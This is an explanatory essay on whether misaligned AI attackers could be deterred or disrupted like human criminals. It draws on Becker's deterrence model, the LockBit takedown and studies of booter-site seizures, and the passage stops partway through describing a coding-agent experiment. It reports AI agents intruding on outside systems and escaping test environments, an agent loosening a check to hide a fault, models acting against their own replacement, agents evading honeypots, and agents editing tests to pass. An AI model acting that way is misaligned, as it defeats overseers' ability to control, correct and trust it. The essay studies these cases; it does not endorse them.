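# Could a misaligned AI attacker be deterred or disrupted like a human criminal?

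## What stops human attackers, and what would have to be true of an AI

Deterrence prevents an act by making people expect harm from it, or no gain. Criminal law relies partly on deterrence, as do efforts against cybercrime, in which police try to identify the attackers, arrest those they can reach, and recover the money. These efforts assume that the attacker is a person, and in 2026 that assumption was wrong several times. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) catalogues 18 incidents in which AI agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as a command line or a browser, broke rules set by their developers or others. Some of the agents got into outside organisations' systems. In the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, no human directed the attack itself.

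A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An *AI attacker* is an AI system that itself chooses and carries out the attack, as opposed to a tool that a human criminal directs. A criminal who uses AI as a tool can be arrested. If a careless company is responsible for an AI attacker, a court can fine the company, but the people who pay did not pick the target. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) takes its title from this mismatch, in which the people and institutions responsible for the system bear the consequences while the component that selected the action bears none.

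Human attackers have three motives that defenders exploit. They fear arrest. They want to enjoy what they steal, and to turn money in an anonymous account into a flat or a car, they have to go through exchanges, banks and sellers that keep records. Many also hope to retire with the money intact and no warrant outstanding, so being identified years later can still ruin them. Age also helps defenders. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, reports that offending drops steeply at about age 35 even among the most active offenders, though this finding covers crime in general and may not fit cybercrime. Attackers also need somewhere to host their software, a way to take payment, and partners who sell them access or launder the proceeds.

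### Punishment, denial, disruption, incapacitation

A gang that encrypts companies' files and sells back the key can be stopped in several ways. *Deterrence by punishment* prevents an attack by making the attacker expect a penalty that outweighs the gain, as when a prosecutor makes the gang's members expect prison. *Deterrence by denial* prevents an attack by making the attacker expect it to fail, as when companies keep good backups and let it be known. *Disruption* removes what the attack needs (servers, money, accounts, partners), whether or not the attacker fears anything, as when police seize the gang's servers. Prison also prevents crime through *incapacitation*, which the criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, defines as the crimes averted by offenders' physical isolation while they are in prison.

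These measures depend to different degrees on what the attacker knows and thinks. The threat of prison deters only someone who thinks about prison. Backups deter only attackers who know about them, but they also defeat an attacker who tries without knowing. Seizing a server takes it out of use whatever the attacker expected. These differences matter for an AI attacker because nobody understands its inner workings well. Lemieux and Abouzeid expect theories of crime that centre on opportunities, permissions and controls to carry over to AI agents more readily than theories that depend on human feeling or social attachment, because the former require no assumptions about machine motivation. Of the theories they discuss, the closest to denial is situational crime prevention, a school of criminology that advises raising the effort and risk of an offence, reducing its rewards and provocations,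 and removing excuses for it. They consider the transfer plausible on the record of 2026 but have not tested it causally.

Each of these measures can also partly fail. *Displacement* occurs when defenders close off one target, method or provider and the attacker moves to another. It is the standard worry about denial and disruption, and it explains the interest in *chokepoints*, services that many attackers need and few firms provide, so that closing one hurts all of those attackers and leaves them few alternatives. Punishment may lead only to *restrictive deterrence*, in which a sanction changes how, how often or how visibly someone offends without stopping them. For example, a dealer might start using coded language after a friend's arrest. Lemieux and Abouzeid see an analogy in experiments on language models, where penalizing what a model wrote in its visible reasoning made that reasoning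 harder to monitor.

### Becker's rule

The usual account of how punishment deters comes from economics. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, set aside theories of criminal character and assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. Put in money terms, the rule is to attack if

*G* > *q* × *S* + *A*

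where *G* is the gain from the attack, *q* the chance of punishment, *S* the cost of that punishment to the offender, and *A* the value of the best lawful alternative.

This is a simplification. In the reprint of the essay, Becker (1974) writes the expected utility of an offence as *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*), where *p* is the probability of punishment, *Y* is the offender's income from the offence, *f* is the money equivalent of the punishment, and *U* is the utility he gets from each amount. If he is indifferent to risk, so that utility is just money, the expression reduces to *Y* − *pf*, which is *G* − *qS* in the notation above.

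Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack would bring in $200,000, a conviction would cost the attacker the equivalent of $5 million, and he has no significant lawful alternative. At a 2% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $100,000, so he still expects to gain $100,000. At 4%, the expected penalty is $200,000 and he expects to gain nothing. If he could instead earn $60,000 from an honest job over the same period, a 2.8% chance of punishment would be enough to make the attack no better than the job.

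This formula assumes that the offender keeps the loot even if the police catch him. FindLaw reproduces a variant in which he keeps it only if he escapes. The expected value is then (1 − *q*)*G* − *qS*, and the break-even point in the example falls slightly, from 4% to about 3.8%. The change is small because the $5 million penalty is much larger than the gain. If no punishment can hurt the attacker, *S* is zero. Under the first formula, the attack is then worth $200,000 even if detection is certain. Under the variant, it is worth (1 − *q*) × $200,000, so detection still lowers its value, but only through denial, meaning that the attacker loses what it came for.

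Whether *S* is zero for an AI depends on what it includes. Becker counts the cost of imprisonment as the prisoner's forgone earnings plus the value he places on the restrictions on his consumption and freedom, so the same sentence costs some people more than others. A language model earns no wage and buys nothing for itself. Restrictions on its freedom are a less clear case, because a system that is trying to do something does worse at it without its tools.

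The formula gives *q* and *S* equal weight. Doubling either the chance of punishment, to 4%, or its cost, to $10 million, raises the expected penalty to $200,000. Since police and courts are expensive, Becker concludes that a government could save money in the special case of risk-neutral offenders by catching very few and punishing them very severely. But Nagin's 2013 review of the evidence on real offenders concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. *Deterrence*, his companion review for economists from the same year, repeats this conclusion. It finds that studies of police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, while studies of lengthening already long sentences show at most a modest one.

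California's "three strikes" law threatened offenders who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Arrest rates in that group were about 20% lower than in a comparable group, a small effect for so large a threat. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crime had no visible effect on gun homicide. When young men reached the age of adult criminal liability, their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points, but the study found no convincing change in the offending they reported. The strongest result that Nagin cites comes from a randomised trial in which people who owed court fines paid them when faced with a short but imminent and nearly certain stay in jail. The experimenters called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin stresses the word "cells" because certainty deters only if the consequence is unpleasant.

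There is no strong reason to expect that the greater deterrent effect of certainty over severity would carry over to an AI attacker. One explanation for this effect in humans is that arrest alone brings disapproval from friends and family and a loss of standing, which may be worse than the formal penalty. Another, from the National Institute of Justice, is that criminals know little about the sentences for particular crimes. An AI agent has no family to disgrace, and it can look up the sentencing tables. If it chose by expected value, severity and certainty would count equally, as in Becker's special case, but this assumes that the penalty affects its choices at all.

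### What the rule requires of an attacker

Punishment can deter someone only if they expect it, want to avoid it, and can avoid it by complying.

People meet these conditions to different degrees. The blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes Nagin's 2013 essay, which uses "deterrables" to mean people who pay attention to sanctions. It also quotes the essay on the finding that experienced offenders rate their risk of being caught lower than novices do, because they lower their estimate each time they avoid capture.

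Anticipation is probably the easiest condition for an AI system to satisfy. A capable model can describe the likely results of an intrusion, including arrests. DeBardeleben argues that predicting a consequence is different from bearing it. He imagines an agent in charge of a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent may predict that a looser numerical tolerance will hide a fault in the physics model, and loosen it anyway because the deployment rewards a finished run. Better foresight would only help it find a cleaner shortcut. He writes that the agent has no career to protect and that "prison cannot deter it".

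An AI system could "mind" a penalty without suffering. *How to Count AIs (2026)*, a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, considers the objection that penalties work through fear and pain, which AI systems lack. It answers that an agent is anything that behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. On this behavioural definition, a sanction matters to a system if the sanction gets in the way of those states of affairs and the system acts to avoid it. Some writers go further and hold that AI would be easier to deter than people are.

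A *conditional threat* is carried out only if the forbidden act is done, which gives the threatened party a reason to comply. People who discuss punishing AI tend to overlook this condition. A bank robber who stops committing crimes stays out of prison. But if a developer retires every model after a year, obedient or not, threatening to shut down the disobedient ones at the end of that year gives its models no added reason to obey.

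### Three kinds of AI attacker

Which of these conditions an AI attacker meets depends on what kind of attacker it is, and the literature often groups together cases that have little in common.

One kind of AI attacker is an agent that uses illicit means to complete an assigned task. DeBardeleben reads the Hugging Face intrusion this way: the system "did not abandon its assigned objective" but kept pursuing it after the containment had failed. Lemieux and Abouzeid find a similar pattern in each of the three groups of incidents they study most closely, in which an agent with a goal found the permitted route blocked and substituted its own. Such an agent stands to lose only the task. It has no evident use for money beyond the job and no plans for the following year, so threatening its future would not deter it. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore recommend feasible goals, guards on the illicit routes,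 and approved ways to give up. In Becker's terms, an approved way to give up raises *A* by improving the lawful alternative, even though nobody can make the punishment worse.

A model with long-range goals of its own would have something to lose, but those goals would also give it a reason to get out of reach of the people threatening it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question (2026)* models an agent that can either cooperate with humans, who may shut it down, or confront them at some loss of reward. The agent's choice depends heavily on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward weighs against present reward. Agents with a low γ do not confront humans even when shutdown is quite likely, because they place too little value on the future they would save. As γ approaches 1, a minuscule chance of shutdown can be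 enough to make confrontation the better choice, even when the loss is large. This result is mathematical, not an observation of any existing system, though experimenters have seen current models act against their own replacement in simulated settings. DeBardeleben warns that building self-preservation into AI systems so that penalties can deter them could produce systems that resist shutdown or conceal defects.

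Another kind of attacker is a copy of a model running outside its developer's control. A model consists of its *weights*, a file of numbers that anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run. Each running copy is an *instance*, which an operator can stop while the weights and other copies remain. Imprisonment incapacitates a burglar because there is only one of him, but stopping an instance ends the attack only if no other instance carries on the work. This kind of attacker differs from the others in where it runs, not necessarily in what it pursues. An escaped copy might still be working through an old assignment, or it might have long-range goals. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, both of which have happened, from full escape, which as of October 2026 has not. Evidence from the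 2026 incidents therefore concerns agents whose developers could still switch them off, and it cannot settle how an escaped copy would respond to a threat or how long it would last.

### The claim that deterrence fails

Several writers have concluded that punishment will not work on AI attackers at all. In *AI Replication*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) asked how an AI system that wanted to copy itself would get computers. It could do honest freelance work, steal, or break into machines and use them without paying. Theft pays best but attracts the police. Rohlf doubted that the police would deter an AI as they deter people, writing that there is "no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers". He inferred that any policy against cybercrime that relies heavily on arrest will remain incomplete.

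*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) reaches a similar view from military strategy. In its discussion of a powerful AI outside human control (section 3.4.4), the paper argues that deterrence relies on an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a highly capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Once such an AI can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect.

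Neither work does much to test this claim. Rohlf calls the area understudied and introduces his judgement with "something tells me". The Los Alamos paper gives the matter one paragraph, without a case or an experiment, and allows that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term. Rohlf is right that a vector of numbers on a disk has nothing to lose, but the attacker is a running instance. By his own account it must acquire processors, memory, storage and a means of payment, all of which somebody could take away. His remark about vectors does not address the open question of whether the prospect of losing these things would change its behaviour.

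The argument from Los Alamos has a different weakness. An AI that preserves itself has something at stake, and a highly capable one can presumably perceive a threat and weigh it. In the rest of the passage, Generous and colleagues describe replication and an independent power supply, which affect whether anyone could carry out the threat. In Becker's notation, they set out to show that *S* is zero but mostly give reasons why *q* would be small. Threats are also hard to carry out against human criminals in countries that will not extradite them, and there the difficulty is a matter of degree.

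In October 2024, Rohlf also rated the likelihood of autonomous replication "extremely low" in the short to medium term, partly because no model at the time could find and exploit weaknesses in real time. That reason no longer holds, since the agents in the July 2026 intrusion escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. His other reason was that a model would have to earn or steal enough to keep itself running, and no incident has yet tested this.

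## LockBit: a police operation against a ransomware business

Rohlf worried about policies that rely heavily on arrest. The police forces that pursued LockBit, for several years the world's busiest ransomware gang, could not rely on it much because the man they believe ran the gang lives in Russia. They announced two arrests on the day they made the operation public, but directed most of their effort against the gang's servers, accounts and reputation. LockBit survived in a smaller form, and ransomware as a whole kept growing.

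### How the business worked

LockBit offered ransomware as a service. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files until the victim buys the key. A core team wrote the software and maintained the servers, while hackers known as *affiliates* paid to join, broke into organisations and ran the software there. *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group*, published by Britain's National Crime Agency in February 2024, describes the arrangement. An affiliate prepared an attack in LockBit's control panel, stole the victim's data, often with a LockBit tool called Stealbit, and encrypted the machines. The ransom, paid in cryptocurrency, bought the key and a promise to keep the stolen data off LockBit's *leak site*, a dark-web page where the gang listed victims and published the files of those who refused to pay. Affiliates of such services usually keep 70 to 80% of each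 ransom, and one new service offers them 90%, according to *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026).

No court will enforce any of these promises. An affiliate has to trust the core team to honour the agreed split and protect his identity. A victim has to trust that the key will work and that the gang will delete the data. The LockBit name was valuable because it made strangers more willing to take these risks, so police could hurt the gang by discrediting the name.

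This kind of distrust can bring down a gang with little help from the police. BlackCat, a rival service, closed in March 2024 after an affiliate publicly complained that it had cheated him of his share of a ransom. According to Krebs on Security (2024), a cybercrime news site, the complaint apparently prompted the closure.

### Operation Cronos

On Monday 19 February 2024, police replaced LockBit's leak site with a notice telling visitors to return at 11:30 GMT the next day for more information (Dissent, 2024, *Developing*). The National Crime Agency had already infiltrated the gang's network, and it now had the source code and controlled both the leak site and the panel in which affiliates built their attacks. Its partners seized the Stealbit servers in three countries and took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates. Eurojust (2024), the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, gives a total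 of 34 servers in eight countries. Police also identified over 14,000 accounts that the gang had used for stolen data or infrastructure and referred them for removal, according to Europol, the EU's police agency (OCCRP, *International Operation Targets Notorious LockBit Ransomware Group*).

LockBit also lost its hold over some victims when it lost the servers. The gang had been about to publish files from Fulton County, Georgia. Krebs on Security reported that within a week the gang was regrouping and threatening the county with a new deadline. When the deadline came, LockBit removed the county from its site and claimed that officials had paid, which they denied. Security experts thought the gang was bluffing and had probably lost most of the data with its servers. The police also found over 1,000 decryption keys and had more than 2,500 by May, so victims who got a working key from them had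 one less reason to pay.

The money was harder to reach. Police froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, and the US Treasury blocked ten wallets held on exchanges including Binance and KuCoin, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. An exchange can freeze coins that it holds for a customer, but not coins in a wallet to which only the criminal has the key. The freezes worked because LockBit's members wanted to turn their takings into ordinary money and had used companies that the police could instruct.

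The arrests in Poland and Ukraine relied on both fear and incapacitation. The United States had two more defendants in custody and unsealed charges against two Russians it could not arrest. The Australian Federal Police's *International police operation takes down world’s most harmful ransomware criminals* reports three further arrest warrants. Security Boulevard reported that another affiliate, Mikhail Vasiliev, was sentenced to about four years in a Canadian prison.

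For the rest of that week, the National Crime Agency posted new revelations about LockBit every day on the leak site where the gang had shamed its victims. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) describes how police exposed nearly 200 affiliates there. The agency's director, Graeme Biggar, said of the gang, "we know who they are, and how they operate." An affiliate who read this had to consider that the police might know his name, and that LockBit had failed to protect it. Victims also learned that the seized servers still held data from organisations that had paid to have it deleted.

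In May, the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* identified "LockBitSupp", the gang's spokesman and administrator, as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national. He had been so sure of his anonymity that he had offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. The United States offered a reward of up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. It also charged him on 26 counts and, with Britain and Australia, froze his assets and restricted his travel. Sanctions can also reduce a gang's income, because victims in those countries may break the law if they pay a sanctioned person.

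The agency published figures that made the work look unattractive. Of the 194 affiliates it had identified, 148 had built attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims, but 39 of the negotiators appeared never to have received a ransom. At most 80 of the 194 had therefore earned anything, although affiliates had paid thousands to join. This news lowers the gain that a recruit can expect (*G* in Becker's notation), whatever he believes about prison. The agency also showed that LockBit lied about disciplining its affiliates. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBitSupp apologised and claimed to have expelled him, but the affiliate stayed and built 127 more attacks.

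### What the operation achieved, and what came back

The National Crime Agency reported in May 2024 that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% since February and that 69 affiliates remained active, compared with 194 identified as having used the service up to February. That comparison probably exaggerates the loss, since some of the 194 may already have left by then. The agency was also assessing its own operation after less than three months. But it had found that LockBit was filling a new leak site with old victims and other gangs' attacks, which suggests that the business was struggling.

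The size of the earlier business is uncertain. The seized systems showed more than 7,000 attacks built between June 2022 and February 2024, and at least 2,110 victims who entered some negotiation. Estimates of the amount extorted range from at least $100 million in the US charges against Khoroshev to more than $500 million in SC Media and over $1 billion from the UK government.

In 2025 LockBit seemed close to finished. Someone broke into its new panels, left the message "Don't do crime" and published an internal database, according to Arete's *LockBit Ransomware Group Suffers Data Breach*. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) listed LockBit among the groups that stopped posting new victims in the second quarter. But in September LockBit returned with a new version, LockBit 5.0, and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. Check Point reports that LockBitSupp led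 the relaunch.

The counts below come from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). Those for the latest quarter come from Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026), which reports Check Point's data.

| Period | LockBit on leak sites | All groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 20–30% of all victims listed | 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024 |
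| October–December 2025 | 79 victims (3%) | 2,416 |
| January–March 2026 | 163 victims (8%), fourth place | 2,122 |
| July–September 2026 | outside the top ten | 2,830, a record |

The recovery did not last, and LockBit posted fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) counted 26 and 33 victims in two consecutive weeks of June, then only four to ten a week from early August. Even the counts for the good quarters may be inflated. LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour* (2026) checked the more than 110 claims LockBit posted in December 2025 against earlier leaks and found that only 48 were new.

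Criminals write these listings themselves, and victims rarely confirm them. Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, cites a separate count of 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter, of which victims had confirmed 247. This is a reason to distrust the exact totals, but false claims would have to have become much more common to explain the near tripling since early 2024.

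Much of LockBit's share went to other gangs. Check Point Research describes a repeated pattern in which police disrupt a service, its affiliates scatter, and the surviving services take them in. The founder of The Gentlemen, one of the two largest gangs of late 2026, had worked for LockBit and then for its rival Qilin, which he left over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. This is displacement, though more of the affiliates than of LockBit itself. New brands are also easy to create. In the third quarter of 2026, 117 ransomware brands claimed at least one victim, 42 of them for the first time. An earlier Check Point Research report, on the third quarter of 2025, concluded that police operations had had limited long-term effect on the overall number of victims. Studies of other takedowns have measured such effects over time, but the evidence here only compares conditions before and after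 the operation.

### Did it make ransomware pay less?

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments totaled about $1.25 billion in 2023. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis's later figures of $892 million for 2024 and about $820 million for 2025. Payments fell by more than a quarter in 2024, the year of the police operation, and changed little in 2025.

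These totals grow after publication because Chainalysis finds more payments as more addresses come to light. It collects payment addresses from ransom notes, dark-web posts and the firms that help victims, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Its first total for 2024 was $813 million, which has since risen. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* points out that if the 2025 total rises in the same way, to just over $900 million, the 8% fall becomes an increase of just under 1%.

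The share of victims who pay has fallen much more clearly. Computing gives rates of 79% for 2022, 72% for 2023 and 64% for 2024, and Chainalysis estimates 28% for 2025. Part of the sharp drop in 2025 may come from how analysts count attacks, since claimed attacks rose by 50% that year while total payments stayed almost flat. But Coveware, a firm that handles ransomware incidents, also finds that fewer than one in four incidents end in payment, so the trend is unlikely to be only an artefact of counting.

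Policing is one of several plausible causes of the fall in 2024. When the number of posted victims dipped in the second quarter of 2025, Check Point Research named continued law enforcement, victims' growing reluctance to pay, and changes gangs had made to reduce their own risk. These causes overlap. A company may refuse to pay because it has backups, or because the police have shown that LockBit kept data it had promised to delete. BlackCat's collapse in spring 2024 also removed a large earner from the market. Nobody has separated these effects, and timing alone cannot show how much of the 2024 fall Operation Cronos caused.

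### Attackers whom the police cannot arrest

Khoroshev was living in Voronezh, Russia, when the United States charged him, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Naming him did not end his career, since the relaunch sixteen months later was led under the LockBitSupp alias.

Some attackers in Russia may be protected by ties to the government as well as by their location. Authorities later named Aleksandr Ryzhenkov as a LockBit affiliate who had sought at least $100 million in ransoms. They linked him to Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group that, according to SecurityWeek, may also have spied for the Russian government.

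A state that shelters criminals can stop protecting them. ITPro's *Latest arrest places LockBit firmly in the crosshairs of international cyber police* reports that in January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, raided members of the ransomware gang REvil and said the United States had asked for the arrests. A sheltered criminal's chance of punishment, *q*, is therefore small but depends on politics, and he has some reason to avoid embarrassing the state that shelters him.

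LockBit's choice of victims may reflect this caution. Organisations in the United States once made up over half of its victims, but only about 21% in the first quarter of 2026, when Italy, Brazil and Turkey had larger shares than before. If the gang was avoiding the country that pursued it hardest, this is restrictive deterrence, and the harm moved to other countries. Check Point Research leaves open the possibility that the new affiliates instead came from different places and attacked targets they knew.

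### Do they really want to retire?

At the end of May 2019, the operators of GandCrab, an earlier ransomware service, announced their retirement on a criminal forum. They boasted that they had earned about $150 million in a year and put it into legitimate businesses. If they had, theirs was the kind of retirement that the threat of later exposure could spoil. But a few months later, researchers at the security company Secureworks reported that REvil, which was already active when GandCrab closed, shared code with it and was probably the work of the same people.

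REvil later attacked customers of the software company Kaseya and demanded $50 million from the computer maker Acer. It disappeared in July 2021 and was back by September. If the link to GandCrab is right, at least some of the people who had announced a comfortable retirement were still working, and the announcement mainly let them drop a brand that was attracting attention. This case covers only the people behind one or two services, and some affiliates surely do stop. But it suggests that the wish to retire is weak leverage over the most successful criminals, who are the ones with enough money to retire.

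Exposure may even weaken that wish. While Khoroshev was anonymous, he could have stopped and kept his freedom to travel and spend. Once three governments had published his name, he faced charges and sanctions whether or not he stopped. His case could still frighten other gang leaders who remain anonymous.

### What needed a frightened person

The seizure of the servers, source code and decryption keys did not depend on how LockBit's members reacted. An automated attacker that stored its stolen data on those servers would have lost it too. Freezing accounts would also have worked against such an attacker, provided that it kept its money where an exchange could block it. Arrest, too, stops someone who is not afraid, but only an attacker with a body can be locked up.

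The warnings to affiliates worked only on those who believed them, feared the consequences and could make themselves safer by leaving. Damaging LockBit's reputation didn't depend on fear, because even a fearless partner will avoid a service that fails to pay him or leaks his identity, as long as he has other options and his own interests to protect. An AI attacker that does all the work itself, through copies of the same model, would have no affiliates to scare away. But if it bought stolen passwords from a criminal or hired someone to cash out its money, police could frighten that person in the usual way.

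LockBit seems to have recovered fastest from the measures that depended least on fear. The gang was regrouping within a week of losing its servers, but its network of affiliates has taken far longer to rebuild. Researchers cited by Help Net Security suggest that affiliates who left for rivals formed new partnerships and chose not to return. This explanation is tentative because few affiliates have explained their decisions. If it is right, the part of the police operation that did the most lasting damage is the part that an AI attacker without human partners could most easily ignore.

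## Attack-for-hire websites: what arrests, warnings and seizures measurably changed

The LockBit figures only allow a comparison of the months before and after a police operation, and most of the counts come from criminals' own listings. The effects of police action can be measured better for *booters*, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic to knock it offline. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and an attack lasts a few minutes. Police believe that most customers are minors, who use booters to throw opponents out of online games or interrupt school exams. There are tens of thousands of attacks a week, enough for a police action to produce a visible drop in the number.

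### Counting the attacks

Many booters bounce their traffic off other people's servers. They send a server a small request with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre run decoy servers (*honeypots*) that seem usable for this and record the requests without flooding the victim. The records identify the victim but not the attacker. Most booters also advertise a running total of their attacks, which the researchers recorded every week. An operator could invent these totals, but statistical checks found little sign of it, and large drops appear in both sources at the same times.

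Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, fitted a regression model for counts to the honeypot data from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form:

ln(expected attacks in a week) = constant + 0.010 × week + month effect + *c* × *D*

*D* is 1 in the weeks after an event and 0 otherwise, so *c* measures how far attacks departed from the usual trend and season. The trend was for attacks to grow about 1% a week. For an FBI operation in December 2018, *c* was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.675, attacks were roughly 32% below the model's prediction without the operation.

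| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over vDOS, a large booter (December 2017) | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the biggest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices (October 2018) | −40% | 8 weeks |
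| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend, then matched them with events in the news. The table therefore omits events without such a drop, such as the prison sentence given to the operator of the Titaniumstresser booter in April 2017. Two events can also coincide with the same drop. In December 2016, during the 13 weeks credited to the HackForums closure, police in 13 countries acted against booter customers and made 34 arrests.

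Differences between countries make it more likely that the events caused the drops. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in Germany, Poland and the United States but did not fall significantly in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

The deepest drop came with the Mirai case, but its size varied widely between countries, and other events were disrupting the market at the time. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about court cases has no consistent effect. The two longest effects followed actions that closed many shopfronts at once. One of these took very little effort, since HackForums closed its booter section after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. Booters could also be disrupted through their payments. An earlier study that Collier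 and colleagues cite found that after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, although vDOS probably stayed profitable.

### Warnings in search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when someone in the UK searched for booters. The advertisements told young users that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK addresses had been growing throughout 2017 (with a trend slope of 3.2), though more slowly than attacks on the United States (5.3). During the campaign, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1. The number of attacks on UK addresses stayed flat until August, then spiked and began to grow again.

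The comparison assumes that attackers mostly target people in their own country, which is plausible for quarrels between gamers. It also covers only two countries, and nobody assigned the advertisements at random. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that police forces elsewhere in Europe later ran the same kind of campaign, with mixed short-term results. But the British campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, and its apparent effect lasted longer than that of any seizure.

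### How quickly the sites came back

Vu and colleagues studied the largest set of seizures up to that time. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under nearly the same name with a different ending. In May 2023, police seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized in December. All 11 returned, in a median of 42 hours.

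After the December 2018 seizures, one attack-for-hire site moved to a web address its operators had already registered. Within three days, the new site was among the million most visited on the web, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020).

Customers were slower to return, and the reopened sites drew 80 to 90% fewer visits than the originals had. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% after the first wave. The drop was statistically significant in all four datasets, but only for the type of attack most associated with booters, and it lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave had no clear effect on attack numbers.

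Even the first result may overstate what the police achieved, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the datasets show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The recovery is easier to explain, because the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and small new ones filled part of the gap.

The National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters, which let visitors register and then showed them a warning. They attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded after roughly a week. The agency's larger aim was to make customers suspect that the next site they tried might belong to the police, and forum users started warning one another about traps. Vu and colleagues also found more talk of arrest than five years earlier and much less belief that booting is legal. Police still combine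 seizures with messages. In April 2026, according to headlines collected by the security company Aviatrix, they seized 53 domains and emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop.

### A warning on the intruder's screen

The researchers in these studies could not assign warnings at random, but those running an experiment at the University of Maryland could. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon, Alper and colleagues put computers on the internet solely for people to break into. Some displayed a banner threatening legal sanctions once an intruder was inside, and the others displayed nothing. The first trial used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions. The second used 502 and recorded 3,768.

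The banner significantly shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of repeat intrusions. This is restrictive deterrence, since the intruders kept offending but reduced their exposure. The banner did less to shorten repeat visits on computers with a fast connection, possibly because these are more useful to an intruder, for instance for attacking other computers, and a vague threat is less likely to outweigh that gain.

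A shorter intrusion may be just as harmful, because copying a password file may take only a minute. Two follow-up studies therefore matter here, since they looked at what intruders did once inside. In *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2015), Wilson, Maimon and colleagues tested whether a surveillance message affected the commands intruders entered, and presented the results as further evidence of restrictive deterrence. In *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (2017), Testa et al. examined whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions. The warning had no statistically significant effect on the probability of either, according to a summary in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*. The banner reliably shortened visits, but the evidence that it limited the damage is weak.

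### Showing warnings to AI agents

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of this experiment that randomly shows warnings to some AI agents after they break into a computer, although Anthropic has looked at cues that a target is off limits. Researchers do build honeypots for AI agents, but to detect or mislead them. The decoys surveyed in *Say Shibboleth* (2026) plant text that tricks an agent into revealing itself or sabotaging its own attack. Agents can learn to avoid such traps. One attacking agent correctly identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and in 19% when they didn't. AI customers might learn to avoid fake booters in the same way.

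Two experiments from 2026 tested whether warnings reduce milder misconduct. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave AI coding agents 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so code that followed the specification could not pass them all. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or tailored its code to pass the faulty one. In half of the 600 attempts, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every change to the files.

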